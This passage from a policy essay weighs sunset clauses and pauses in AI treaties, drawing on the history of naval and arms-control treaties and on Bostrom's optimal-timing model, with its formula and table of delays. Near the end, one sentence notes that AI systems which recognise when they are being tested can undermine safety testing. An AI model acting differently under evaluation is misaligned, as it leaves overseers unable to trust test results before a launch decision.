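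Forethought argues that AGI will serve mainly commercial purposes, which would make Intelsat a closer model than the Manhattan Project or CERN. Intelsat's 1964 agreement ran three years past its target date, and the delay did little harm. But a similar delay after a rapid leap to superintelligence could leave an AGI project's interim board in charge of the world.

A compromise might work better for such a body. At the deadline, the project would stop training new models but keep running its existing ones, under guard, until the members agreed on a successor. The freeze would hurt every member, including the majority shareholder, so all of them would have a reason to negotiate. But it would be dangerous if a rival outside the project could catch up in the meantime.

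### Preparing for the day it expires

The naval powers prepared for the end of their treaty. By 1935 Japanese designers were working on the *Yamato* class of battleships, nearly twice the treaty's size limit. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed. Companies could likewise spend the last years of an AI treaty stockpiling chips.

Battleships took long enough to build that rivals had time to respond. *King George V*, the first of the two British ships, entered service almost four years after its keel was laid, whereas a large training run takes months.

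A treaty that continues by default still has this problem if members can leave. Japan's notice, for example, gave everyone an expiry date two years ahead. A shorter notice period leaves less time to prepare, but also less time to change the leaver's mind. MIRI's drafts try to solve this by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. That works only against a state that leaves alone, because if the treaty lapses, every state is released at once and keeps its chips.

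### The cost of waiting

A pause can also do harm by lasting too long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who has to decide on a risky operation. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at launch, launching now still lengthens the average life when:

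(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97 per cent

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time, so that a delay saves some lives and costs others. In his simplest version, the delay that gives people the longest expected life is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

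Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
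| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

When research is very fast, a delay of a few years is enough. When it is very slow, waiting gains so little that the best choice is often to launch at once, unless the risk is extreme. The bottom left-hand figure rests on assumptions close to MIRI's position that catastrophe is very likely and alignment research has made little progress. Under those assumptions, Bostrom's model would recommend a halt of decades, as Scher and colleagues do. Much of the disagreement between a five-year treaty and an open-ended one is therefore about how high the risk is and how fast research can reduce it, and nobody knows either.

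In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay usually gets longer if people care less about the distant future, and it gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he often favours hurrying to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A sunset clause that started to run when AGI arrived would fit that advice, whereas MIRI's halt would stop the work before AGI.

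The main objection, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that the model leaves out future generations. He notes that his own 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best if they lowered the risk of extinction and one counted everyone who might ever live. The model also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Someone who thinks, as Aguirre does, that narrower AI tools could supply most of the medical benefit would expect a ban to do much less harm. It also initially assumes that one person or body chooses the date, but rival governments with vetoes cannot act as a single decision-maker. Bostrom accepts that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

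In another version of the model, developers test the system as they make it safer, launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This does better than launching on any fixed date. The result counts against relying on an expiry date alone, or on a ban with no procedure for lifting it. But it assumes that the tests are informative, and AI systems that recognise when they are being tested undermine that assumption.

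### A pause that nobody gets round to ending

Bostrom also explains how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone wanting it to. Governments could keep postponing superintelligence for a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter cold water in a minute. This could happen even if every decision-maker were perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may prefer to wait a few decades, and the next will have its own reasons to wait.

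He thinks competition would usually prevent this, because a leading company that pauses on its own has to resume when a rival catches up. The danger is greater with a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. If such a body's mandate continues by default, it can delay without a vote.

The treaty record suggests that agreements governments can leave more often fail by collapsing than by lasting too long. Four of the five arms-control treaties have ended, and the AI Futures Project uses the decay of the START treaties as an argument against a very long halt. A cap that any state can easily quit therefore seems better off continuing by default, because it needs some protection against neglect. The fear of permanence should weigh more for a monopoly on building AGI, since a member that left would still be unable to build its own. The legal monopoly should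 lapse unless the members renew it, even if the guard on its models stays in place.

A treaty can let some provisions expire by default and keep others in force, as the London Naval Treaty did. Its limits on ships expired at the end of 1936, but its rules on submarine warfare stayed in force "without limit of time". An AI treaty could let its training cap expire and keep the chip register and the inspections, so that governments would at least see a race beginning. Governments would still depend on each other's cooperation, however. Meduza's *The last remaining U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty expires in less than a year* (2025) recounts that Russia blocked American inspectors and then suspended its part in New START in 2023, when the treaty still had three years to run.
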